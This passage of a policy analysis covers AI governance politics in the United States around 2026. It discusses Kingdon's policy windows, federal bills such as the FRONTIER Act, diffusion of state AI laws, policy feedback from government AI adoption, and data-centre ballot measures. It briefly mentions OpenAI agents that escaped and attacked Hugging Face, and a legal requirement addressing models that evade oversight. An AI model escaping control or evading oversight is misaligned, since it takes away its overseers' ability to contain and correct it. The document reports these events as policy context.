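Local votes were much clearer, with opponents of data centres winning 40 of 41 ballot contests and little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The public has therefore settled on a problem, but that problem is buildings, electricity bills and water. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard a broader concern from voters, who felt that the world was "less and less in their control", which is close to what concerns structural researchers. When asked what policymakers could offer worried workers, he admitted that nobody yet had a robust set of answers. In Kingdon's terms, the public mood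 was receptive, but the policy stream contained almost no proposals.

A national poll from September suggests wide support for some response. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. A similar share wanted the government to protect workers. Few thought either party had an advantage on AI, so an entrepreneur could come from either one. "Human control" is ambiguous, though, and some respondents probably had rogue machines in mind while others were thinking of automated decisions such as loan rejections.

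### Do the leading bills contain a structural remedy?

| Proposal | Main content | Relevance to dependence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Safety plans, audits and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models | None directly, though it leaves states free to regulate use |
| AI Kill Switch Act, Rep. Ted Lieu | Companies must be able to shut down their systems, and the government can order it after certain catastrophes | None directly |
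| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | A pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Would slow the technology, but not the use of existing models |
| Framework by Sen. Maria Cantwell | Federal standards and testing, plus human oversight in employment, health care and credit | Closest to a limit on delegation |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act, Sens. Mark Warner and Mike Rounds | A commission on supporting workers as AI changes jobs | Could recommend better data |
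| AI AGENT Act, proposed by Warner | Lets verified AI agents use large online platforms on a consumer's behalf | Resembles the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose, but would also increase reliance |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to pay licensed outside verifiers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A slow transfer of hiring, lending and policing decisions to AI would never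 meet that definition, because it involves no single incident.

Besides the survey questions, Trahan and Obernolte's June draft included research programmes to track AI's impact on jobs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The July bill turned only one part of the draft into legislative text. It came in the same week that the public learned of OpenAI's escaped agents, and one co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not stay secret. This sequence fits Kingdon's theory, since the sponsors already had a solution when the escape helped them promote it. No similar event drew attention to the worker data, though the sponsors might have dropped it anyway because a narrower bill is easier to pass.

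Cantwell's framework, which she released on 7 October, comes closest to a structural remedy. It would let people challenge decisions that AI influenced and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), receive timely review by a qualified human decision-maker. It singles out AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which insurers or public programmes decide whether to approve care in advance, and names Medicare's WISeR scheme. But the framework outlines principles without legislative text, and most of it concerns catastrophic harm. It would also still allow organisations to automate every initial decision.

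None of these proposals would carry over into January unchanged, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in a House committee in September, will have to reintroduce it. They could add to the text then, and lobbyists could press them for additions.

### Three entrepreneurs

Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad federal preemption, has his own bill, which according to Keith would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and disclose incidents, and would protect staff who reveal problems. Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. He is also considering mandatory audits and how to stop companies from influencing auditors they choose and pay. He thinks the public would support audits, but his colleagues want to avoid expanding government.

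In Kingdon's account, a withdrawn bill can still help its cause, because legislators have read it, opponents have shown their objections and the sponsor can revise it. Kingdon called this process softening up. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, starting in January, so Fiefia knows when he can try again. His bill covers developers and would do little about dependence. But as a Republican who already argues for oversight without a larger bureaucracy, he would be a plausible sponsor for a short public list of the decisions that Utah's own agencies leave to AI.

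Scott Wiener has had more success. After the veto of SB 1047, he returned with a narrower law, which New York and Illinois have since imitated, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). In November he won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, had held for decades. He has shown most of the habits that Mintrom and Cairney describe, especially a willingness to concede details and try again. But he will start as one new member among 260 Democrats, and he is known mainly for his work on catastrophic risk. The part of his agenda most useful for addressing structural risk is a plan to revive the US Digital Service to advise federal agencies on AI's benefits and risks (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Its staff could also record what each agency had handed over to AI.

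Cantwell has the strongest position because she is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She has also practised coupling. She and three colleagues had long promoted the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the federal AI testing centre a basis in law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft incorporated the Act's text. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, she told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the federal government must take the lead in testing advanced models. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* describes her October framework as a possible sign that Congress is starting to agree on an approach, since parts of it build on other members' bills. So far she has put far less effort into human review than into testing.

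### A vacant role

No member of Congress appears to have championed measuring disempowerment. Warner comes closest. He co-sponsored the bill on reporting AI layoffs, and his proposed workforce fund, which would draw on tax revenue from data centres, includes money for better workforce data. But he would count jobs, and an organisation can hand its decisions to AI without cutting any. Researchers such as Moon and Boudreaux have a candidate measure but no legislator to promote it.

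Keeping humans as decision-makers has more champions, each for one kind of decision. Cantwell could act for patients and borrowers. In California, state senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 7, the vetoed bill on automated dismissals. Manny Rutinel, who will enter the US House in January, sponsored a Colorado law that would have required risk assessments for AI used in employment, housing and lending, though the state later replaced it. His experience is closer to the structural problem than Wiener's because his law dealt with how organisations use AI. None of the three has publicly argued that delegating many separate decisions to AI adds up to a larger danger.

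A policy entrepreneur could seek to amend existing proposals instead of starting a new campaign. Two of the leading ones, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government order a model out of use. An official considering such an order would need to know which hospitals, banks and benefit offices relied on the model and whether they could manage without it, and might hesitate to use the power without that information. An amendment could require large customers in critical sectors to report which functions depend on a given model and how long they could perform those functions by hand. Sponsors worried about rogue AI would have a reason to accept it, and the reports would supply part of the missing indicator.

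Health care offers a similar opening for human review. Democrats have promised early votes on health coverage, and when an algorithm delays a patient's treatment, the victim is identifiable. An entrepreneur could attach Cantwell's review requirement to that agenda. The requirement would cover a small share of the decisions that concern researchers who study structural risk, but Kingdon noticed that a success in one area often makes the next easier, because it sets a precedent and leaves people who know how to repeat it.

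Others, including the AI industry, will try to use the same policy window. Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry political funds, backed candidates in both parties. Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One expects the industry to accept rules in principle but resist strong ones. A company could offer Congress a voluntary reporting scheme, and legislators who wanted to show progress before 2028 might accept it.

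### Can anyone see a window before it closes?

Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the event. An analyst can say that the streams had met and the entrepreneur was skilful if a law passes, or that the window was never really open if it fails. Kingdon accepted that advocates can misjudge a window. As of December 2026, nobody can tell whether the elections opened a window for human review or only for limits on data centres.

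In *Straightening the Three Streams* (2015), Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer tried to make the theory more testable by rewriting it as a set of hypotheses about when windows open and when entrepreneurs succeed. Some windows are predictable because they follow a calendar. Congress must pass 12 spending bills every year, and National Law Review points out that AI measures without veto-proof support could be included in such must-pass laws. State legislatures convene in January, when several new attorneys general also take office. Texas's Nathan Johnson has promised a 30-day audit of the state's consumer, competition and employment laws for gaps on AI.

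A calendar shows when officials will have to decide something, but not whether they will choose a particular proposal. Disasters and scandals are not scheduled. Advocates can still prepare without predicting when an opportunity will come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window for limits on dependence has a one-in-five chance of opening in any year and stays open for six months, while drafting a bill and finding sponsors takes a year. A group that starts work when a window opens will always finish too late, while one that already has its bill ready has a 67 percent chance of at least one opportunity in five years (1 − 0.8⁵).

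The calculation depends on the one-in-five figure, and the theory gives no way to estimate it. If the true chance were one in fifty, the group would have less than a 10 percent chance in five years and might do better to spend its money on research. Readiness is therefore easiest to justify for cheap proposals that suit several possible windows, such as survey questions on delegation or reports on which services depend on a model. Congress could include either in a spending bill, an AI safety law or the response to a large outage. A tax on AI revenue would take much longer to draft and would suit few windows.

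## Would limits on AI dependence spread from one government to another?

When one government passes a law, others may copy it, improve on it or try to profit from being laxer. Political scientists call this policy diffusion. It matters here because most of the proposed limits on AI dependence would do little if only one state or country adopted them. Public lists of automated decisions and rights to opt out of such decisions have already spread between US states, often in weak forms. Taxes on AI revenue and limits on what firms may delegate would probably spread more slowly, because governments would fear losing business to neighbours that did not adopt them.

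### How researchers detect diffusion

States may pass similar laws because they face the same problem, without influencing one another. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, tested both explanations together. For every year, they estimated the chance that a US state without a lottery would adopt one. The estimate depended on the state's own traits, such as the condition of its budget, and on how many of its neighbours already had a lottery. In simplified form,

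chance of adopting this year = F(a + b × own traits + c × neighbours that have adopted)

where F turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A state leaves the data once it adopts, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. If c is positive, states become more likely to act after their neighbours do. For lotteries, both a state's own traits and its neighbours mattered. Many later studies of diffusion use this method, which is called event history analysis.

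A positive c does not explain why neighbours matter. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, looked for the reasons in three types of anti-smoking policy that the 675 largest US cities adopted between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms:

- **Learning:** a city watches how a policy works for earlier adopters.
- **Competition:** a city considers what it could lose to places nearby, for instance if smokers drive to restaurants in the next town.
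- **Imitation:** a city copies a larger one because it wants to resemble it, whatever the policy achieves.
- **Coercion:** a state government pushes cities towards a policy or stops them from adopting it.

The effect of imitation faded sooner than the other effects. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, larger cities were better at learning, worried less about economic losses and relied less on imitation. Limits on AI that might drive business away are therefore most likely to start in large cities and states.

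Local laws can also affect the state above them. They may build support for a state law (a snowball effect) or satisfy the people who were demanding one (a pressure valve effect). Shipan and Volden's earlier study, *Bottom-Up Federalism*, found that anti-smoking policies moved up from cities to states. According to the Ford School, this happened where legislatures were professional and health advocates were strong. Limits on AI dependence have no equivalent of the health lobby yet, so a city that published a list of its own algorithms might satisfy local demand without leading to a state law.

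### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, five states compete with one another and none has a law limiting delegation to AI. If the states don't influence one another, each has a 5 percent chance of adopting the law in a given year. If they learn from one another, each earlier adopter raises that chance by five percentage points. If they fear losing business, each other state without the law lowers it by one point.

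| | Yearly chance, no other state has acted | Yearly chance, two others have | Yearly chance, all four others have | Average number of states with the law after ten years | Chance that no state has acted after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.0 | 8% |
| Learning | 5% | 15% | 25% | 3.1 | 8% |
| Fear of losing business | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0.6 | 61% |

States can learn from each other's experience with a law only after one of them has adopted it, so learning does not change the chance that none will. Fear of losing out to competitors deters states most before then, when no competitor has the law. Advocates of a costly limit therefore need a way to help the first adopter more than a way to persuade later ones.

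A trigger clause lets a state pass a law without having to act alone. In 2013 Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, but it would take effect only after four other states, including one on its border, had passed similar laws and the north-eastern states with such laws had a combined population of 20 million. The law never took effect. Vermont passed a labelling law without a trigger in 2014, and it came into force in July 2016. Congress replaced it with a national disclosure standard later that month. A state that goes first can therefore force an issue onto the national agenda, but the national law may not be the one it wanted.

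### What drives state AI laws

Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* reports that state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 measures. Researchers have studied these bills and found fewer signs of diffusion among them than their number might suggest.

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) applied Berry and Berry's method to the years before ChatGPT. Legislators introduced 181 AI bills between 2018 and 2022, and 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt a law when unemployment or inflation was high. They were somewhat more likely to adopt one if they had large economies or if Democrats controlled the whole state government, though the evidence for these two effects was weaker. Laws in neighbouring states or in states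 with similar politics made no significant difference.

The data include so few laws that the analysis could have missed a moderate influence between states. The inflation result is also hard to interpret, because Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. Anything else that changed nationally in a high-inflation year could have caused the effect. The unemployment result has a similar weakness, since unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted many legislative sessions.

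If the unemployment result holds, it counts against campaigners' expectation that job losses will lead to limits on AI. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI bills in hard times because voters think AI destroys jobs. But the bills of that period often promoted AI, and legislators might respond differently to a bill that restricted it.

In the study's analysis of individual legislators' votes, predicted support for a bill that protected consumers from AI was 99.8 percent among Democrats and 84 percent among Republicans. These votes were on bills that had reached the floor, where most bills pass. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, the parties did not differ clearly. Most legislators would see a limit on delegation as consumer protection, so it would probably spread first among states that Democrats control.

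Later work by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had similar findings. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that younger, richer and more Democratic states introduced the most AI bills. They write that some other states lack the money and staff to write such laws, while others are sceptical of regulation. A well-drafted model bill might be enough in states that lack resources, but advocates would need a different argument or ally in sceptical ones.

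A bill's content also affects its chances of passing. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills from all 50 states into three themes, using their status on 20 October 2025. Of the 114 bills on responsible governance, 44 (38.6 percent) had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust. Bills to protect individuals had the lowest pass rate. An earlier, smaller count, also from Brookings, *How different states are approaching AI*, found a similar pattern. Governors had signed 4 of 22 bills on government use of AI, but only 2 of 29 on automated decisions and high-risk systems.

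A register of the decisions that agencies leave to AI belongs with the governance bills, and a right to contest a decision belongs with the protections. The gap between the two groups may exist partly because many governance bills only set up a task force or a study. Denford and colleagues suggest explanations for each pattern, such as resistance from technology companies, but call them speculative.

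Rich states also have more failed bills and higher failure rates. This is compatible with Parinandi and colleagues' finding that states with large economies were more likely to adopt a law, because a state that introduces a hundred bills can pass more of them than a state that introduces five and still have a lower success rate. Kim's 2025 dissertation on more than 600 bills, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, also found that bills in states with larger economies were less likely to pass. Bills were more likely to pass if they had many co-sponsors and if their sponsor belonged to the party that controlled both the legislature and the governorship.

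### How much do legislators copy?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University searched directly for copying from model bills, which are templates that organisations offer to legislators. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) compared 1,804 state and federal bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills: one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one reportedly from Workday, which sells human resources software, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group. They counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences matched it by 80 percent or more.

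| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, about 1.4 percent, closely followed one of these templates. Pham and colleagues think press coverage of Workday's role and campaigns against its template may partly explain why the template lost ground in 2025. That is encouraging for advocates, because public attention may have slowed a template from a company that sells the kind of software it would regulate.

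The count would miss a bill that borrowed from a California law, because Pham and colleagues did not compare every bill with every other. It would also miss a bill that took an idea and rewrote it. Kim did compare state bills with one another in a dissertation, and most of the similar text came from legislators who reintroduced bills in their own state or filed duplicates in the same session. Only a little came from another state's earlier session.

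Ideas can still spread without shared wording. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, reports that at least 19 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws since California did so in 2018. Most of these laws regulate automated decisions or profiling, and they often let people opt out when a decision affects things like credit, housing or work. Kohler sees the laws as echoing Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

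This is the best evidence so far that a remedy close to the structural problem can spread. But the GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by having an official take a genuine part in each decision, however quickly. Some of the American laws have the same limit. An opt-out also protects only people who know about it and use it, so most decisions could still move to AI in a state that adopts the right.

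Laws on autonomous vehicles show which parts of a policy states are more willing to adopt. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) lists state laws on these vehicles from 2010 to 2023. Eighteen states had authorised testing on public roads, which attracts companies, but only five had protected the data that vehicles collect. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that privacy rules take more time and expertise, and that states copy such policies less. Legislators who want a new policy also often warn that a neighbouring state might take their businesses. The study is descriptive and does not measure how much each factor matters, but the pattern suggests that limits on delegation may spread less readily, because they take more time and expertise than permission to test and do not attract companies.

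### From California's SB 53 to New York and Illinois

The clearest case of one government copying another's AI law concerns catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In September, California enacted SB 53, the narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law, and they completed the amendments in 2026.

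| | California, SB 53 | New York, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | New York, after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
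| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |

New York copied California's revenue threshold and its reliance on published safety plans. It dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut its fines by 90 percent, but it kept its shorter deadline for reporting most incidents and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It did not adopt California's whistleblower protections or its plan for a public computing cluster. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also regulates the largest developers.

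New York could not have learned from the results of California's SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026, after Hochul had signed New York's law. Imitation is a better explanation, and so is competition, because matching California kept New York from being the stricter state. Hochul presented the law as a common benchmark for the two states. The companies also had a reason to prefer one set of rules to two.

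All three laws concern catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act in Congress define catastrophic risk in almost the same terms, and the FRONTIER Act counts only single incidents. Legislators are therefore copying a definition that leaves out slow harm, and each copy makes the next drafter more likely to start from it.

SB 53 comes close to the structural problem where it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. An amendment could also require them to disclose which internal decisions the models make without human approval. If New York and Illinois copied the amendment, the public would learn how much the companies that know AI best rely on it.

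Laws on how organisations use AI have spread less well. The Colorado law that Manny Rutinel sponsored, passed in 2024, would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take care to prevent discrimination. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, arguing that it would harm job creation and business investment. Colorado delayed its own law, then replaced it. Fear of losing business seems to have mattered more for these laws than for SB 53, which covers only a few companies that cannot easily give up customers in California. A law on use covers thousands of employers, some of which could expand elsewhere.

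### Which structural remedies could spread?

The sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people adopt a new practice more readily if it has a clear advantage, fits what they already do, is simple, can be tried on a small scale and has results others can see. Todd Makse and Craig Volden applied his list to 27 criminal justice policies in US states and found that such traits affected how readily states adopted them. The table applies the idea to remedies for AI dependence. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these traits for AI policies.

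| Remedy | Cost | Visible results | Small-scale trial | Fear of losing business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of agencies' automated decisions | Low | Yes, anyone can read it | Easy, one agency at a time | None |
| Disclosure by large employers | Low for the state, moderate for firms | Partly | Easy, largest firms first | Low |
| Right to human review | Reviewers' pay | Yes, in complaints and reversed decisions | Easy, one type of decision at a time | Low for public bodies, moderate for firms |
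| Limits on what firms may delegate | High for firms | Costs appear long before benefits | Hard, because rivals outside the trial gain | High |
| Tax on AI revenue | High for firms | Revenue is visible, any effect on dependence is not | Hard | Depends on whom it taxes |

Registers of the automated decision systems that agencies use are the measure most likely to spread. Vermont passed a law requiring one in 2022, and Connecticut, Texas and California did so in 2023. These states differ widely in politics, so registers do not seem to depend on Democratic control. But a state can adopt a register and list nothing in it. California's covers only "high-risk" systems, and in 2025 the state's technology department reported that agencies used none, although the prison system used computer-generated scores to estimate who would reoffend. A better model bill would specify which decisions are covered,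 such as those about benefits, parole or school places, and require an auditor to check the register.

Rights to human review are a harder case because their costs grow with use. A state that reviewed every contested benefit decision would have to pay for staff, and neighbouring governments would see that expense before any gain in citizens' influence. The first adopters could help others learn from the policy by publishing how often reviewers reversed a decision. If reviewers overturned a fifth of refusals, officials elsewhere would have a practical reason to copy the policy even if they had never heard of gradual disempowerment, but it might stop spreading if reviewers overturned hardly any.

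### Would a European rule travel?

Policies spread between countries through similar mechanisms. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) distinguishes four theories, which emphasise norms set by expert communities and international organisations, pressure from powerful states, competition for investment and exports, and learning. Epistemic communities therefore matter here too, and researchers who agreed on a measure of reliance on AI could help that measure spread.

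The best-known theory of how European rules spread is the "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Other governments may copy an EU law, or companies may apply the EU's standard everywhere because separate products for each market would cost too much. The GDPR spread in both ways. Brazil's data protection law drew on it, and firms such as Apple and Google adopted its standards globally.

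Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU's AI Act will repeat this success. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which no single government sets the rules for the rest. Instead, governments facing a shared and uncertain problem try different policies, watch one another and copy selectively.

His first argument is that developers can build AI into cars, medical devices or hiring software differently for each country, while global platforms are hard to divide that way. He also expects the market for AI applications to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms. His second argument is that much of the AI Act sets procedures, such as keeping a risk-management system, and leaves standards for later. Other governments could most easily copy its outright bans, its register of AI systems and its requirement that people be told when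 they are dealing with AI.

Crum wrote before the Act's main duties applied, so he is predicting its influence from its design. He may also underestimate how concentrated the market for the most advanced models is. The few companies that train them may find it cheaper to document each model once for all countries. So the Brussels effect could work for rules about how companies build models even if it fails for rules about how organisations use them.

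This is a problem for limits on dependence, because companies can easily provide human review in some countries and not others. A bank can hire reviewers for its European customers and let software decide for everyone else. A design requirement would spread further. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, and a supplier that builds an override button for Europe might leave it in every version. The EU has postponed these duties, so nobody can yet check whether suppliers will do this. Even if they do, customers outside Europe would have no duty to use the button.

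The Act also does not directly address AI's effects on jobs, as Crum points out, so even exact copies would omit much of what concerns structural researchers. American legislators have already copied the Act selectively. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* notes that some state bills drew on it.

How much competition between countries matters for a tax on AI revenue depends on the tax's design. Developers can move to avoid a tax on companies based in a country, but they gain little by moving if the tax is on sales to customers there. Digital services taxes use the second method. France introduced one in 2019, and Britain, Italy and Spain soon did the same despite competing for technology investment. Pressure from the United States was a larger obstacle, because most of the companies affected were American. The United States threatened tariffs,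 and in June 2025 Canada dropped its tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. For a country that taxed AI sales, American retaliation would probably be a greater risk than companies leaving.

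## Do early AI adoption policies create the groups that later block or demand limits?

A policy that limits or promotes AI survives later elections, lobbying and budget cuts more easily if some group would object to losing it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics through the groups, resources and expectations it creates. So far, governments' AI policies have mostly benefited the companies that sell AI and the organisations that buy it. Support for data centres has also provoked strong opposition, but mostly over land, water and electricity bills rather than reliance on AI.

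### How policies gain and lose defenders

In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson identified two main ways that policies shape later politics. Policies give people and organisations resources and incentives, such as money, skills or a reason to lobby. They also provide information and cues that affect how people understand politics and their own place in it. Pierson also described lock-in, in which people make commitments because of a policy, such as training for a job it created, and each commitment makes the policy harder to undo.

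Suzanne Mettler found that American veterans who used the education benefits of the 1944 G.I. Bill later took a greater part in public life. In *The Submerged State* (2011), she described benefits that have a weaker effect on participation because they reach people through tax breaks or private companies. Recipients often do not realise that government is helping them, so they have no reason to defend the policy, while the companies know what they would lose.

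A policy can also undermine its own support. In 2015 Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways this happens. A policy may impose losses that organised groups did not expect. Politicians may campaign on them, because voters mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Or new alternatives may make the existing policy look worse. The same policy can win defenders in one group while turning another against it.

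### Older Americans and Social Security

Older Americans were once the age group least likely to take part in politics, according to *Discussion Questions for 17.317, U.S. Social Policy*, a set of university course notes. Congress created Social Security, the federal pension programme, in 1935. It had few recipients in its early years, and the officials who ran it did much of the work of protecting it from cuts.

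Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the programme then changed its recipients. Pensions gave older people more money and let them retire, which left them time for politics. Receiving pensions also gave older people a shared interest, so parties and groups such as AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, had an obvious set of people to organise. Workers feel that they have earned their benefits because they pay into the programme.

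The results became clear in 1981, when President Reagan proposed sharp cuts to Social Security benefits for people who retired early. The Senate condemned the proposal within days, by 96 votes to none. Two years later Congress raised the retirement age, but only for people who would turn 62 in 2000 or later, so the change did not affect anyone close to retirement.

Older people also became healthier and better educated over these decades, which could explain some of their activity. Campbell's best evidence against that explanation comes from poorer pensioners. When Social Security is at issue, older people on low and middle incomes are more likely than wealthy ones to vote, donate to campaigns and write to their representatives, according to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of her work. Wealthier people usually participate more, so general prosperity would not produce this pattern, but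 it makes sense if the people who depend most on a programme are most willing to defend it.

### Who gains from early AI policies

| Policy | Who gains | Who loses | When reversal becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchases of AI | Suppliers gain users, some staff gain AI skills, and officials in charge of AI gain a larger role | Rival suppliers, and staff whose work shrinks | When offices have rebuilt their procedures around the product |
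| Support for data centres | Developers, construction workers and counties that tax the buildings | Neighbours, other electricity customers and state budgets | When a state signs a long agreement or building begins |
| Automated public services | Contractors and finance ministries | Caseworkers, and applicants whose cases are unusual | When the savings are in another budget and experienced staff have left |

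In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on federal AI. One told agencies to speed up their use of AI, appoint chief AI officers, and apply safeguards such as human oversight to high-impact uses. The other, on purchasing, told them to avoid depending on a single supplier. That August the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 for a year's access and Google charged 47 cents.

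The companies used those low prices to attract future customers. Federal employees who learn to work with a product while it is discounted will probably want to keep it at full price. Chief AI officers will also have reason to support more adoption, much as the officials who ran Social Security supported that programme.

The OMB rule on suppliers makes it easier for an agency to switch AI companies, but not to move work back to people. Even switching companies can be slow. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over their military use, but gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on them six months to do so. The order ended up in court. An agency that wanted to replace AI with trained staff would probably need more than six months.

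Adoption is spreading, but many organisations could still easily stop using AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 11 agencies whose reported uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 over the same period, before the GSA agreements existed. The Census Bureau's business survey suggests that roughly a fifth of US firms use AI, and Eurostat put the figure at 20 percent for EU firms with at least ten employees in 2025. Both surveys count a firm that uses AI to draft newsletters the same as one that uses it to choose whom to hire, so they are weak evidence of how much firms depend on it.

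Subsidies for data centres create long-lasting commitments. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment, and the state legislature's audit commission valued the exemption at $928 million for the 2023 financial year. It runs until 2035, and companies that invest enough can extend it to 2040 or 2050. Loudoun County, near Washington, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in property tax from data centres. Homeowners there would face higher taxes or poorer services if the buildings closed, so many have a stake in the industry even if they dislike it. Construction unions often support new projects, which could divide the labour movement over AI.

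Automating public services can give contractors a direct interest in expanding the automation. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments and earn a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The companies would notice at once if the pilot ended, but most patients may not know it exists.

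Governments can reverse automation when it fails visibly. In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare offices, and about 1,500 state employees moved to a contractor. Call centres and online forms replaced applicants' individual caseworkers. After complaints about lost documents and wrongly refused benefits, the governor cancelled the contract in 2009 and the state brought back more face-to-face help. The state then spent years in litigation with IBM.

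Public budgets may make automation hard to reverse even before anyone loses their skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits office employs 100 caseworkers at $80,000 each. It buys an AI system for $1 million a year and keeps 40 of them, so its yearly costs fall from $8 million to $4.2 million. To go back, it would have to train 60 new caseworkers, at a one-time cost of $30,000 each, or $1.8 million in total. It would also need an extra $3.8 million every year, and the government may already have committed that money to schools or a tax cut. Those who benefit would then have a reason to oppose bringing back the caseworkers, even if they had no opinion about AI.

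### The backlash against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which used complete counts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

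Other totals differ because trackers include different measures and dates. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions that month. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that the online election guide Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures over the whole year, and that 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November went against developers. Earlier in the year, Monterey Park, California, passed what Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers* describes as apparently the first ban enacted by voters, with 86 percent in favour among votes counted by the next day.

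Many of the November measures were partial limits. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 percent voted to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts of power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). But Hubbard, another Ohio city, banned them at any size, as KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) reports. One measure in Kansas placed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), which makes it harder for a later council to lift the ban.

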